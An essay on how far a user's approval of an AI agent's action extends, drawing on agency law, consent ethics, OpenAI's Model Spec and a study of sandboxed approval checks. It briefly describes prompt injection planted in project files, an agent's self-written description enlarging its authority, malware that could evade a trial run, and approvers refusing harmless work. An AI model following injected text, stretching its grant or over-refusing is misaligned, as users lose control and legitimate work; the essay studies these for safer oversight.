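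Within that boundary, the agent still has to choose means proportionate to the goal and avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the agent show the list before unsubscribing and offer to archive the old emails instead, so that the user can recover them. Starting to delete the emails immediately counts as a violation, even though the user asked for it. Here, an agent that considers the purpose, a tidier inbox, acts more cautiously than one that follows only the wording of the request.

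OpenAI also limits new goals more tightly than section 2.02(1) does. It says an agent should never pursue goals in ways "that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions", and "logically dictated" is a stricter test than "incidental". If a user describes a quarrel with a colleague, the agent can suggest what to say, but it may not message the colleague on its own, even if that would help. The stricter test seems sensible for a program that can send a thousand messages before anyone notices, though it would be odd for a human agent such as an auctioneer.

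In October 2026 OpenAI replaced this version of the rulebook. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This moves the company's language further toward the purpose reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One change he regrets is that users can now explicitly set aside the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before.

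Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the rulebook. This is a bigger problem for the purpose reading than for the literal one, which does not rely on the agent's judgement. If the scope of an approval depends on the agent's sense of what is proportionate, flaws in its training also distort what the approval covers.

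OpenAI already sells always-on agents, called dots, on roughly these terms. Users give dots goals and define what they can do on their own, according to its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

### Approving a plan

In practice, the purpose reading is most often applied to plans, which are more specific than a bare goal but broader than a single call. The person approves a short list of steps, and the agent makes whatever calls each step involves. Zhou and Zhang defend this idea by arguing that several tool calls may carry out one decision the user has already made, so another call needs no new approval if it stays within that decision.

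In the running example, an assistant has to prepare a report from a set of approved records and send it to a contact at a partner firm. The plan might have three steps: read the records, draft a summary, and send the summary to Alice. The assistant might make forty calls to carry out the plan. If it retries a file that failed to open, or rewrites the draft twice, the approval covers those calls because they belong to steps the person accepted. No step includes sending the summary to a second contact, Bob.

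A plan also commits the agent to one route and rules out others. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of producing the same report. The assistant could process the approved records on the user's own computer, or it could retrieve a wider set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Even if both would give an adequate report, the second plan may require every permission the agent requests for it, including permission to upload the data. An agent that started with the outside service could truthfully tell the approver that it needed to upload the data, and the approver would have no way of knowing that another plan needed no upload.

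This is a serious difficulty for the purpose reading, because what a purpose "requires" is not settled until someone has chosen a plan. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing the plans first. Let *G* be the permissions that the agent already has, Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) the set of plans that achieve the goal *g* to at least quality *q*, and *A*(π) the permissions that a plan π needs. The agent looks for a plan π in Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, which means a good enough plan that needs no new permissions. It asks for more only if it finds no such plan.

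In the example, *G* contains permission to read the approved records and to email Alice. The local plan needs only the permissions in *G*, so the purpose does not require the upload, and the agent has no justification for requesting it. Sometimes neither plan is clearly less intrusive, as when one needs access to sensitive local files and the other sends less sensitive data to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang would then have the agent present both plans and state the trade-off.

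Whether the upload is required depends largely on *q*, how good the report has to be. If the outside service draws slightly better charts, an agent that sets *q* high enough will conclude that only that service qualifies and that the upload is therefore required. The user should decide the value of *q*, but few users specify it when they assign the task.

### Expanding the grant in stages

Comparing plans is difficult in practice because an agent often has to investigate before it knows what each plan would need. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing the work in stages.

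1. The user first approves limited exploration. The assistant might list the available records and read their headings, for example, without opening the contents or sending anything.
2. Using what it has learned, the assistant looks for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has.
3. If no such plan exists, it requests the extra permission as a separate approval. The request should explain what additional access it would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

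Zhou and Zhang propose this as a direction for research and have not built and tested such a system. Its appeal is that the person decides about each expansion when there is something definite to decide. At the outset, "May I use outside services if necessary?" is nearly impossible to answer well. After the exploration, the assistant might ask to send twelve specific records to a particular company because the local software can't read their format.

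Staging requires a way to tell an expansion of the grant from a choice the user has already left to the agent. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the two by the role each piece of information plays. If the user has permitted sending the report to the partner's contact, a trusted directory can identify that contact as Alice, which is evidence for a choice within the grant. If one of the records contains an instruction to copy in Bob, that instruction is a proposal for wider disclosure, which a record has no authority to approve. A generous version of the purpose reading could treat copying in Bob as part of keeping the partner informed. Under Zhou and Zhang's distinction, however relevant the instruction is to the task, only the user or someone else with the power to widen the grant can add a recipient.

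Asking for approval at each stage brings back the prompts that the purpose-based view was supposed to avoid, and the exploration itself can expose private material. Someone who has approved two stages may also find it awkward to refuse the third, when most of the work is done.

### When the agent writes the purpose

So far the purpose has mostly come from the user. In an approval prompt, though, *P*(*d*) comes from a description that the agent usually writes, so the agent helps decide how much authority it has.

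This view can go wrong even when the agent is honest. Suppose the agent that proposes `make clean` describes it as "Prepare the project for release" instead of "Remove build files", as a language model could easily do in a loose summary. If the user approves, *P*(*d*) arguably includes changing the version number and publishing the result, neither of which the user had in mind.

People read the description in a prompt to find out what the command is for, and few who accept it would think they were granting the agent wider powers. The legal model doesn't support that reading either. Under section 2.02(1), the objectives that count are the principal's, as the principal's own words and conduct express them.

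Some evidence also suggests that approvers miss many mismatched actions when they rely on the agent's account. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 language models acted as approvers. They caught 30% of mismatched actions when shown the agent's account, against 98% when shown a card made from the call itself. No people took part, so the result is direct evidence only about automated approvers.

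A card made from the call corrects the account of the action, but it can't establish the purpose. For `make clean`, it would show little more than the command itself. A more complete remedy uses the most reliable source for each: the user's own request for the purpose and the call for the action. The agent's description is then only a claim to check against both, so it could narrow an approval but never widen it. If the agent writes "Remove build files" and the command deletes the source code, the user can object that they approved only the removal of build files. If it writes "Prepare the project for release", that description doesn't authorize anything the user hadn't asked for.

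This is harder to maintain in a long task, because the agent keeps restating what it is doing. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary can mix facts with approvals, so that nobody can later tell what the person approved. They propose linking each statement in the summary to the original evidence. Even when the person agrees to a scope, the agent may have partly written it. In OpenAI's London example, the agent put $4,000 in the list, though the user had never mentioned that figure. It became a limit only because the user had a chance to read it and object.

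### How general a purpose should be

Even when the purpose comes from the user, it can be stated narrowly or broadly. The person who approves `make clean` wants to remove the build files so that he can get a clean compile, use it to fix a crash, and release the new version on Friday. Each of these goals explains why he said yes, but they authorize very different things. If the purpose is to remove the build files, the agent may delete the folder with another command. If it is to get a clean compile, the agent may also correct an outdated compiler setting. If it is to release on Friday, the agent could argue that the approval covers publishing the new version, and perhaps skipping a slow test.

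The most convincing answer, in outline, is that an approval authorizes the agent to pursue the purpose as the person stated it, and to use the person's wider goals only to interpret that purpose. OpenAI took this position in 2025, saying that a model should consider a user's long-term goals when deciding how to help but should not pursue them on its own. It applied the same rule to its own aim of benefiting humanity, which a model should consider when interpreting OpenAI's rulebook but never act on directly unless instructed to. In a passage from the new version of the rulebook that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI still warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and adds that a prediction of what the user might eventually decide is not a decision the user has made.

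In the example, the user asked the agent to delete the build files and recompile. Because the agent knows about Friday, it can choose the faster of two ways to compile, and it has one more reason to leave the source code alone. It still can't publish anything. A wider goal can help the agent choose between ways of doing what the user asked, or rule some out, but it can't add a new task.

Taking the purpose at the level the user stated it works less well when that level is very broad. "Sort out my inbox" could mean almost anything. OpenAI also says that a good scope should settle the most consequential uncertainties about what the user wants without causing unnecessary interruptions. The London scope fixes the total cost but leaves the hotel open, because most travellers would accept any decent one near Canary Wharf. The purpose should therefore be specific enough that the user would not much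 mind how the agent makes the remaining choices. If it isn't, the agent should propose something narrower or ask. Exactly when it should ask is a question about ambiguous approvals.

OpenAI recognizes that the scope of an approval can be too narrow. A user who has to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything, so no single scope is right for every task. Whether it is safe to approve a purpose as broad as "tidy this folder" depends on whether deleted files go to a recycle bin or are permanently lost.

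Approving even a clearly stated purpose can have consequences that the person never considered. In *Dye v. Tamko* (2018), the case that led ALI to reproduce the comment on section 2.02, homeowners had hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer, Tamko, had printed its terms of purchase on the packaging, including a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration instead of a court. The roofers opened the packages, which counted as accepting the terms. The federal appeals court held that accepting them was incidental to buying and installing the shingles, and reasonably necessary for it, so the homeowners could not avoid the terms by saying they didn't know about them. The purpose was clear and the purchase was ordinary, but the homeowners had still agreed to arbitration through their roofers.

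## The view that approval covers only effects the person could foresee

The homeowners in *Dye v. Tamko* probably never imagined that opening a pack of shingles could take away their right to go to court. On the effects reading, that matters more than whether opening the pack was necessary for the job, because approval covers only *F*, the set of effects that the approver could foresee.

People approve actions because of what they expect to happen. Someone who approves a long shell command usually doesn't care about its wording and would just as happily approve another that left the disk in the same state. If the command unexpectedly wipes the disk, telling him that he approved the text is a poor answer, because he was agreeing to the outcome he expected.

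Approval prompts also exist so that a person can stop a harmful action. A person cannot act to prevent a harm that neither the screen nor their own knowledge would lead them to expect. Treating their click as acceptance of that harm assumes they made a decision they had no chance to make.

### Consent to an act under a description

Medical ethics has a well-developed version of this argument. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argues that people consent to an act only under some description of it. Belief works the same way, so a householder can believe that the man at the door is a plumber without believing that he is a burglar, even if he is both. Similarly, a user can approve "remove build files" without approving "delete the source code", even if one command does both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes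 this point in its definition. In its example, a man consents to a doctor touching his testicles as part of a cancer examination, which is much narrower than consenting to the touch.

According to O'Neill, consenting to something does not automatically mean consenting to its logical implications, its causal consequences, or its more specific aspects. Suppose a user approves deleting every account that has been inactive for a year. Her own old account has been inactive that long, so the description implies that the agent will delete it. The deletion also causes the billing system to drop those customers' invoices, and it runs at noon, when the site is busiest. In O'Neill's view, the user has not consented to any of this merely by approving the deletion. O'Neill's own example is a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, and so has not consented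 to receiving the bad news.

O'Neill objects to the common reply that the person gave implied consent to the effects they could not foresee. O'Neill thinks this reply counts far too much as consent, since it suggests that people consent to whatever they don't actively oppose. People may stay silent only because they failed to notice something, couldn't be bothered to object, or feared the consequences of objecting.

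However, the argument would also exclude some effects the person could foresee. O'Neill says that a patient may not see even the likely consequences of an operation as something he consented to, and concludes that people validly consent to "rather little". If that holds for approvals, a user who approves restarting a server has not consented to the minute of downtime. To avoid this result, the effects reading needs a further premise: someone who could foresee a consequence, and could have refused because of it, has no grounds for complaint when it happens. This premise seems right for the minute of downtime, but it is about fairness rather than what the approver had in mind.

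O'Neill's view of why consent matters fits the effects reading less well. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill argues that consent matters because it gives assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a similar view to a 2007 book by Neil Manson and O'Neill, in which consent requirements guard against abuses such as assault and deceit. On this view, a harm that the agent's description concealed differs greatly from a harm that nobody knew about. The effects reading treats them alike, because the approver could foresee neither.

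### Evidence of what the person agreed to

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, asks which actions a given act of consent permits. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of an owner who lets a friend stay in her summer house while she is away, which leaves open whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog. Dougherty denies that the owner's private intention determines what the friend may do. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, and the friend has a Labrador. The friend may bring the Labrador, even if the owner secretly meant to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of her words outweighs her private intention. For the same reason, the effects reading should not define *F* by what the approver was picturing.

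Dougherty's alternative is the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes in full. At a given time, an action falls within the consent that one person gives another if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The person has given consent and has not withdrawn it.
2. The reliable evidence available sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person intended the consent to apply to that action.
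3. The evidence that the other party would have after making proper enquiries also supports this interpretation.

Suppose a user approves a script that the agent describes as "Tidy the logs". The agent has not opened the script, which also deletes the database backups. The description suggests that the user meant her "yes" to cover running it, but the agent could have opened the file in a moment and found evidence that she did not. The third condition therefore fails, and the approval does not cover the run, even though the agent did not know about the backups. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding could do, so a script that can only affect temporary files needs less checking.

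Dougherty's principle applies to actions and takes conventions and past dealings into account, so it isn't quite the effects reading. But it suggests how the effects reading could rely on what the evidence would show instead of what the person was thinking.

Ichikawa objects that the principle confuses whether someone consented with whether the other person should have checked. In his example, you ask to meet friends in his back yard. He nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. Ichikawa thinks he has consented, but you should still check. Using the yard without checking would be careless, but it wouldn't violate his property rights. On Dougherty's principle, Ichikawa's consent doesn't cover the visit until you have better evidence, and then it does, even though he has done nothing more.

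This growth would be awkward in an approval log. A "yes" that did not cover a command at 10:00 could cover it at 10:05 because the agent had found a clarifying note in between. An auditor could not work out what the approval covered from its record alone. Ichikawa's separation is easier to apply, with one record for what the person agreed to and another for what the agent checked. Woodard adds that the principle requires so much weighing of stakes, conventions and personalities that it offers little of the guidance people need when the two sides disagree.

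### The check that released every claim

In American agency law, an illustration to section 2.02 of the *Restatement* describes an authorized act with an unauthorized effect. Open Casebook sets out the facts. Pat, a photographer, employs Anne as a business manager and authorizes her to endorse and deposit checks from publishers. From what Pat has told her, Anne believes that she may not make agreements that bind Pat in other ways. A magazine publisher sends a check with this statement printed on the back: "Endorsement constitutes a release of all claims." Anne endorses and deposits it. If the publisher still owes Pat for other photographs, the release would cancel that debt too.

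Pat authorized Anne to endorse checks, so the literal reading covers what Anne did. Under section 2.02, though, her actual authority covered her signature as a deposit but not as a release of the claims. An agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction must follow that meaning, and Anne knew that Pat meant only for her to bank checks. The effects reading would divide the act the same way.

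But the result doesn't depend on whether Pat could foresee the release. If Pat had seen a dozen such legends over the years, the release would be foreseeable and the effects reading would cover it, but Anne would still know that Pat had given her no power to settle claims. The illustration supports the idea that authority to do an act need not extend to all its effects, but it doesn't support foreseeability as the test.

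In a similar dispute before the Court of Appeals of Tennessee (2003), a subcontractor sent its project manager to collect a check, and the contractor required the manager to sign a release of all claims before handing over the check. When the subcontractor later sued for additional labor costs, the trial court dismissed the case because of the release. The appeals court reversed because the evidence did not establish as a matter of law that the manager had actual or apparent authority to bind the company. It left open whether the manager had that authority.

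A newer edition of the Open Casebook text adds a comic variation in which Paul hires Adam to buy gaming books. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, who slips in a clause sending Paul's claims over the old bullying to arbitration. The casebook concludes that Adam has no authority to sign. It reaches the same conclusion about a tax and estate-planning lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, an example taken from a real 2018 decision.

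In *Dye*, by contrast, the arbitration clause did bind the homeowners, though they were arguably no more likely than Paul to think of such a clause. The difference seems to be that the shingle terms concerned the shingles, whereas Paul's old grievance had nothing to do with the books. A defender of the effects reading can reply that buyers should expect a sale to come with terms, so the clause in *Dye* was foreseeable. That is fair, but "could foresee" then means something like "should have expected from a deal of this kind", and few of the homeowners would say this describes their own foresight.

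The law on physical injuries supports this view even less. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2023), a model jury instruction, quotes the rule from another American restatement, on torts. Under that rule, consent to someone's conduct is effective for all its consequences unless the person consenting was substantially mistaken about the nature of the invasion or the extent of the harm to be expected, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation. Failing to foresee the harm does not by itself make the consent ineffective.

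Two other features of this law soften the rule. First, courts can interpret narrowly what conduct a person consented to. The American Law Institute (2015) wrote in a draft on intentional torts that people consent to a specific type of contact, "a hug rather than a tackle". Second, a person may attach conditions to consent, and the consent then doesn't protect someone who exceeds them.

Applied to agents, the rule would mean that if a user approved a server restart and it corrupted a file in a way nobody could have known about, the approval would cover the corruption and the user would bear the loss. The approval would not cover that harm if the agent knew the restart would corrupt the file or had described the restart as harmless. This seems a sensible way to deal with pure accidents. But the rule determines who may complain afterwards, and a designer deciding when software should pause has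 good reason to be stricter, because a pause does much less harm than a lost file.

### Orders that a party could not reasonably expect

Commercial law has begun to address unexpected actions by software directly. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt into their own law. It covers contracts that people form or carry out using systems that can act without human review.

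Suppose an office's purchasing agent normally orders 40 boxes of paper a month, then orders 4,000. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the order is attributed to the office because it used the system to place orders. The office cannot deny attribution solely because the order was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the text starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

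Article 8 then offers a limited way out. The supplier may not rely on the order if both of these are true:

- the office could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the office did not expect it.

Two years of 40-box orders would make both easy to show. A new supplier, without that history, might have no reason for suspicion. The office could not then rely on article 8, though it might still rely on other rules, such as the law on mistake. Article 8 applies whether the system malfunctioned, someone interfered with it, or it worked as designed and produced a surprising result.

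The test for what the office could have expected is objective. It depends on factors such as the type of transaction and the parties' past practice. Information about how the system works can also count, although UNCITRAL accepts that a party might not readily understand it. UNCITRAL applies the test as of the time of the action, whereas *F* is fixed at the moment of approval. If an employee had approved a prompt reading "4,000 boxes", the office could hardly argue that it could not have expected the order.

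Article 8 is optional, and some of the people who prepared the text thought a separate rule was unnecessary or even undesirable. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* explains that legislation will also take time, so UNCITRAL has started a joint project to write standard contract terms that businesses can use in the meantime.

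UNCITRAL's article and the American rule on injuries both protect a person from an unforeseen effect only if the other party knew of the mistake, should have known of it, or helped to cause it. This condition is fair to an innocent supplier, who would otherwise pay for the office's choice of software. Neither text deals with a user and the user's own agent, but the condition is often easy to meet in that case because the agent has the text the user saw. If the agent also knows what the command will do, it can tell which effects the user has no reason to expect.

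### Running the command before the decision

An agent can find out what a command will do by running it somewhere safe. Wu and colleagues built and tested Caper, an approval system based on this idea. It works in five steps.

1. The agent proposes a shell command. Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace, which sits in a container, a sealed-off environment with no network access.
2. The command runs in the container while Caper records which files it touches, which connections it attempts and what it prints. The agent does not yet see the output.
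3. Caper condenses the recording into a short report. It keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it shows the lines that changed.
4. An automated approver, which is a language model, reads the report with the user's task, the conversation so far and the command. It then allows or blocks the command.
5. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the changed workspace and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try another way.

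The middle-sized report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw recording. Approvers with the report typically took about three seconds to approve, roughly the same as those without it.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. In 275 of them, text planted in the project is meant to redirect the agent. In 174, the request is reasonable, but the agent could cause harm by mistake. In the other 233, the user explicitly asks for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous.

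The second set, YoloFS-Ext, is designed to isolate hidden effects. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful code is in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request, files and command, differing only in the code inside the tool, as with the two `make clean` projects.

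On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems and 19.7% with no approval at all. Wu and colleagues calculated these rates after correcting errors in SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0% and the best existing system's was 16.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, the rate was 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing systems. Caper blocked one of the 102 harmless twins (1.0%).

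The cleanest comparison replaces the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper and keeps the same agent and approver model. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks then ended in harm, down from 14.8%. The drop on YoloFS-Ext was much larger, to 6.9% from 62.7%. But the agent also got less ordinary work done with Caper, safely finishing 48.6% of the SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% when nothing could block its actions. It also declined or paused to ask the user more often.

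Two tasks that Wu and colleagues describe pose a particular problem for the literal reading, because the user had named the command. In one, the user asks the agent to deploy a project "by running ./tool". The tool deploys it but also replaces a source file with the comment "removed". Auto mode allowed this. Caper's report showed the changed lines, the approver blocked the command, and the agent itself copied the files across. In the other, the user asks for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also drops three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command for losing data without a backup. The approver had to guess a little, since some migrations are supposed to remove tables.

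### Predicted and observed effects

A careful reader could also work out a command's effects by reading the script instead of running it. Wu and colleagues tested this too. In one version, the model that served as approver first read the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. It then decided using that prediction instead of Caper's report.

| What the approver had on YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
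|---|---|---|
| The command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Task, conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0% |

Predictions prevented harm about as well as observation did. The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks, too few to mean much when each system ran each task once. The two differed on the harmless twins, where the approver with predictions still blocked 63 of the 102, including every compiled program, which the model could not read. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, and so the approver tends to refuse.

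This matters for the effects reading because *F* is a set of predictions. A person who reads a script and thinks "this might delete something important" has foreseen a possible harm without learning whether it will happen. A cautious approver will then refuse much harmless work, while a less cautious one will approve and, on a generous account of foresight, accept whatever follows. Observing the effects removes the need to guess. Caper keeps the result of the same run the approver judged, so the lasting changes inside the container are exactly those in the report, except where the report had to summarize them.

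In the last row of the table, an approver that saw the command and its observed effects, but not what the user had asked for, did better than one that also had the conversation. On these tasks, effects alone were enough to separate good runs from bad ones. But the tasks made this easy, since replacing a source file's contents with the word "removed" is a bad sign in almost any project. If an agent deleted a folder of old photographs, an approver couldn't tell from the effects alone whether the user had wanted that or it was a disaster.

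A report also does not help every approver equally. When a weaker model acted as approver, reporting the observed effects reduced the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The experiment shows that software can reveal effects in time for a decision. It had no human approvers, so it did not test whether people would read such reports or foresee more because of them.

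### Effects that cannot be rehearsed

Caper can undo changes only inside its container. It can't take back an email, a payment or a post on a public site, so it keeps the network off during the trial run and reports attempted connections instead. This protects the outside world, but the report shows less of what the command would do there. For example, it can show that a script tried to contact a server after reading a password file, but not what the server would have done with the password. A command that needs a reply before it continues may also stop early, in which case the report won't include its later steps.

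Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns placeholder answers. This would let more commands finish, but any effect that depends on a real reply would again have to be predicted. They also acknowledge that hostile software could detect the trial and avoid doing harm during it, delay the harm, or split it across several commands that each look harmless. Neither set of tasks contains such an attacker.

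The best reply for the effects reading is that many actions on outside systems need no rehearsal, because their parameters, such as the amount and payee of a payment, already show the approver most of what will happen. Rehearsal helps most with commands that run hidden local code. That leaves actions whose text is uninformative and whose effects occur elsewhere, such as triggering a job on a company's live server. The approver can only predict what these actions will do, so under the effects reading the approval covers little.

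### Where the consequences stop

Every action has effects that nobody foresees. Running a command writes a line to a log, warms the processor and uses some electricity. It may also slow the next compilation and make a developer late for a train. If *E*(*c′*, *s*) contains everything that follows from the run, some of it always lies outside *F*, so no approval covers a run completely.

One response is to count only the kinds of effects listed in advance. Caper does this by counting only file changes, connections, output and access to protected data. This limit is easy to apply, but it reflects what the software can record. It excludes the missed train and a customer's anger at an email.

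A more principled response is to count only the effects that would have changed the answer. A similar definition came up while UNCITRAL was preparing its Model Law. It treated an action as unexpected if the party, had it known, would not have made the contract or would have done so only on fundamentally different terms. Let *M* be the effects of the run that would have led the approver to refuse. The approval then covers the run if every effect in *M* is also in *F*. The log line is not in *M*, because nobody would have refused over it, but the lost source code is. This version seems clearly better than the original, but it requires the agent to guess what someone would have decided, which is harder than comparing two lists.

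O'Neill's point about descriptions applies to foresight too, because people can foresee an effect under one description and not another. Suppose a user approves emptying a downloads folder that contains the only copy of a signed contract. He foresaw the loss under the description "the files in the folder" but not under "the only copy of the contract." The test of whether knowing about the contract would have changed his answer shows that the contract matters, but not whether its loss was foreseeable. An agent that can see the file can remedy this by mentioning it by name.

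The loose version of the effects reading also has a problem with effects that the approver foresees. Suppose a user approves a software update, knowing that it will restart the computer and close her unsaved documents. The agent skips the update and just restarts the computer. Everything that happened lies within *F*, so on the loose version the approval covers it. But she accepted the restart only for the sake of the update, so her approval plainly does not cover a restart without it.

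The strict version avoids this by requiring both the same call and foreseeable effects. Alternatively, one can require that the run achieve its purpose and use foreseeability to limit the side effects. Either way, foreseeability only limits what an approval covers, and another condition has to supply the permission.

### Foreseeable by whom, and from what

A user might approve `git push --force` when it is described as "Upload the changes". The command replaces the version of the project on a shared server with the user's own, which can discard work that colleagues have uploaded. An experienced programmer knows this, but a designer who uses a coding agent because she can't program probably doesn't.

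If *F* contains only what the approver actually foresaw, the designer's approval doesn't cover the lost work. But then a programmer's approval doesn't cover it either if he clicked without thinking, so inattention reduces what a person has approved. The agent can't know what either person foresaw, so it could never tell what it was permitted to do. If *F* contains whatever an expert could foresee, the agent has a clear standard, but the designer has approved something she had no way of understanding.

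The most workable standard falls between these and covers what a reasonable person with the approver's known role and experience could foresee from what the prompt showed. UNCITRAL's objective test is similar, as is Dougherty's insistence on evidence that both sides must accept. Under this standard, the programmer's approval covers the loss but the designer's does not, provided the agent had some sign that she was a designer. If it had none, it could avoid the question by adding one sentence to the prompt: "This will delete two changes that Maria uploaded this morning."

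Because the standard depends on what the prompt shows, a company could try to widen every approval by warning about everything. A notice that "this command may modify or delete any file" makes almost any loss foreseeable, if only as a bare possibility. O'Neill made a related complaint that medicine already has more fine print than anyone has time to deal with. Defenders of the effects reading can reply that an effect belongs in *F* only if the approver had reason to expect it in this case. The sentence about Maria's changes meets that requirement, but the general notice does not, since the same words would appear above a harmless command.

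Even this standard judges the scope of an approval by the knowledge of the person, who knows less than the agent. The agent has often read the script, listed the folder and seen who else uses the server. If it knows that Maria is about to lose a morning's work, it has reason to stop both because the designer couldn't foresee the loss and because it knows she wouldn't want it.

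## The agency-law view: approval means what a loyal agent would take it to mean

Under the common law of agency, an approval covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants when the agent acts. This may be less or more than the command on the screen. If an agent knows that a forced upload will wipe out Maria's morning of work, and the user's "yes" did not take that into account, then what the approval covers depends on what the agent can reasonably believe the user wants given that knowledge.

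Courts developed the rule for human agents such as brokers, lawyers and employees, who often work from short instructions while the principal is busy. Lawyers disagree about how much of the rule applies to software.

### What the agent reasonably believes

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action taken. That belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has said or done.

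Each part of this definition limits the agent's authority. An agent who correctly guesses that a user would love a new monitor has no authority to buy one if nothing the user said or did suggests it. An agent who thinks the user wants to keep a file has no authority to delete it, even if the wording of an approval would permit deletion. And a sincere belief about what the user wants does not give an agent authority if no sensible person would have held that belief.

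Section 2.02 explains when an agent's interpretation is reasonable:

1. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs, even if the words would ordinarily mean something else.
2. If the agent does not know, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean. That person has the same background information as the agent and owes the principal loyalty.
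3. The agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must fit what the principal said and did, and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the principal assigned the job.

Suppose a bookkeeper always says "delete" when she means "move to the archive", and her agent has learned this. She approves a call described as "Delete last year's drafts", and the agent permanently erases them. Read literally, her approval covers the erasure. Under agency law, the agent had no authority to erase the drafts, because it had learned what she meant by "delete". A new agent without that history could reasonably have taken the word literally.

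In Dougherty's account of consent, the public meaning of the words outweighs what the speaker privately meant. Agency law gives the same result when the agent is unaware of that private meaning, but the opposite result when the agent knows it.

An agent has to interpret even detailed instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment from the *Restatement* that even when the principal's language is detailed and leaves no real doubt about its meaning, the agent still "must decide what to do at the time the agent takes action". The same is true of an approved tool call, because the agent runs the call after the person approves it.

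Reasonable interpretation can also widen an agent's authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document for delivery by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other services would have charged $100 or $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had the authority to choose FedEx, since the document was urgent and the manager gave no instruction about cost.

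### Loyalty as the standard for interpreting instructions

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, was the Reporter, or main drafter, of this *Restatement*. In a 2014 essay, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, she argues that an agent's loyalty should guide how it reads instructions. An agent is a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act for another person's benefit, and DeMott calls this duty "a benchmark for interpretation" in a passage that Kolt quotes. An agent may not use gaps or arguable ambiguities in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the principal consents.

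In a contract between strangers, each side expects the other to use whatever the wording leaves open, so careful parties write long contracts. If a contract requires "good quality tiles", a builder may supply the cheapest tiles that qualify, and a customer who wanted better ones should have said so. Even detailed instructions leave gaps, but a loyal agent has to fill them in the way that serves the principal, so a short instruction is enough. The *Restatement* gives this as a reason for this duty. Without the duty, a principal would have to define authority in "more elaborate and specific form" to stop an agent from exploiting whatever the instructions failed to mention.

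A user who approves "Book a hotel near the conference" therefore doesn't need to tell the agent not to choose a hotel for the commission it pays. On the literal reading, she would have to think of that rule and state it.

DeMott also points out that principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose. They may think the agent's training will equip it to decide better than they could when the time comes, or that nobody could list every contingency in advance. The vagueness then gives the agent discretion, and loyalty limits how the agent may use it without dictating the choice.

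Loyalty doesn't entitle the agent to overrule the principal. Under section 8.09, an agent must act only within its actual authority and comply with all lawful instructions. An agent who thinks the user has chosen a poor hotel can tell her so, but should book it if she insists. DeMott also considers the harder question of whether an agent may ignore a known preference that it thinks is misguided, when the preference makes no economic difference to the principal.

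### The menagerie and the cobras

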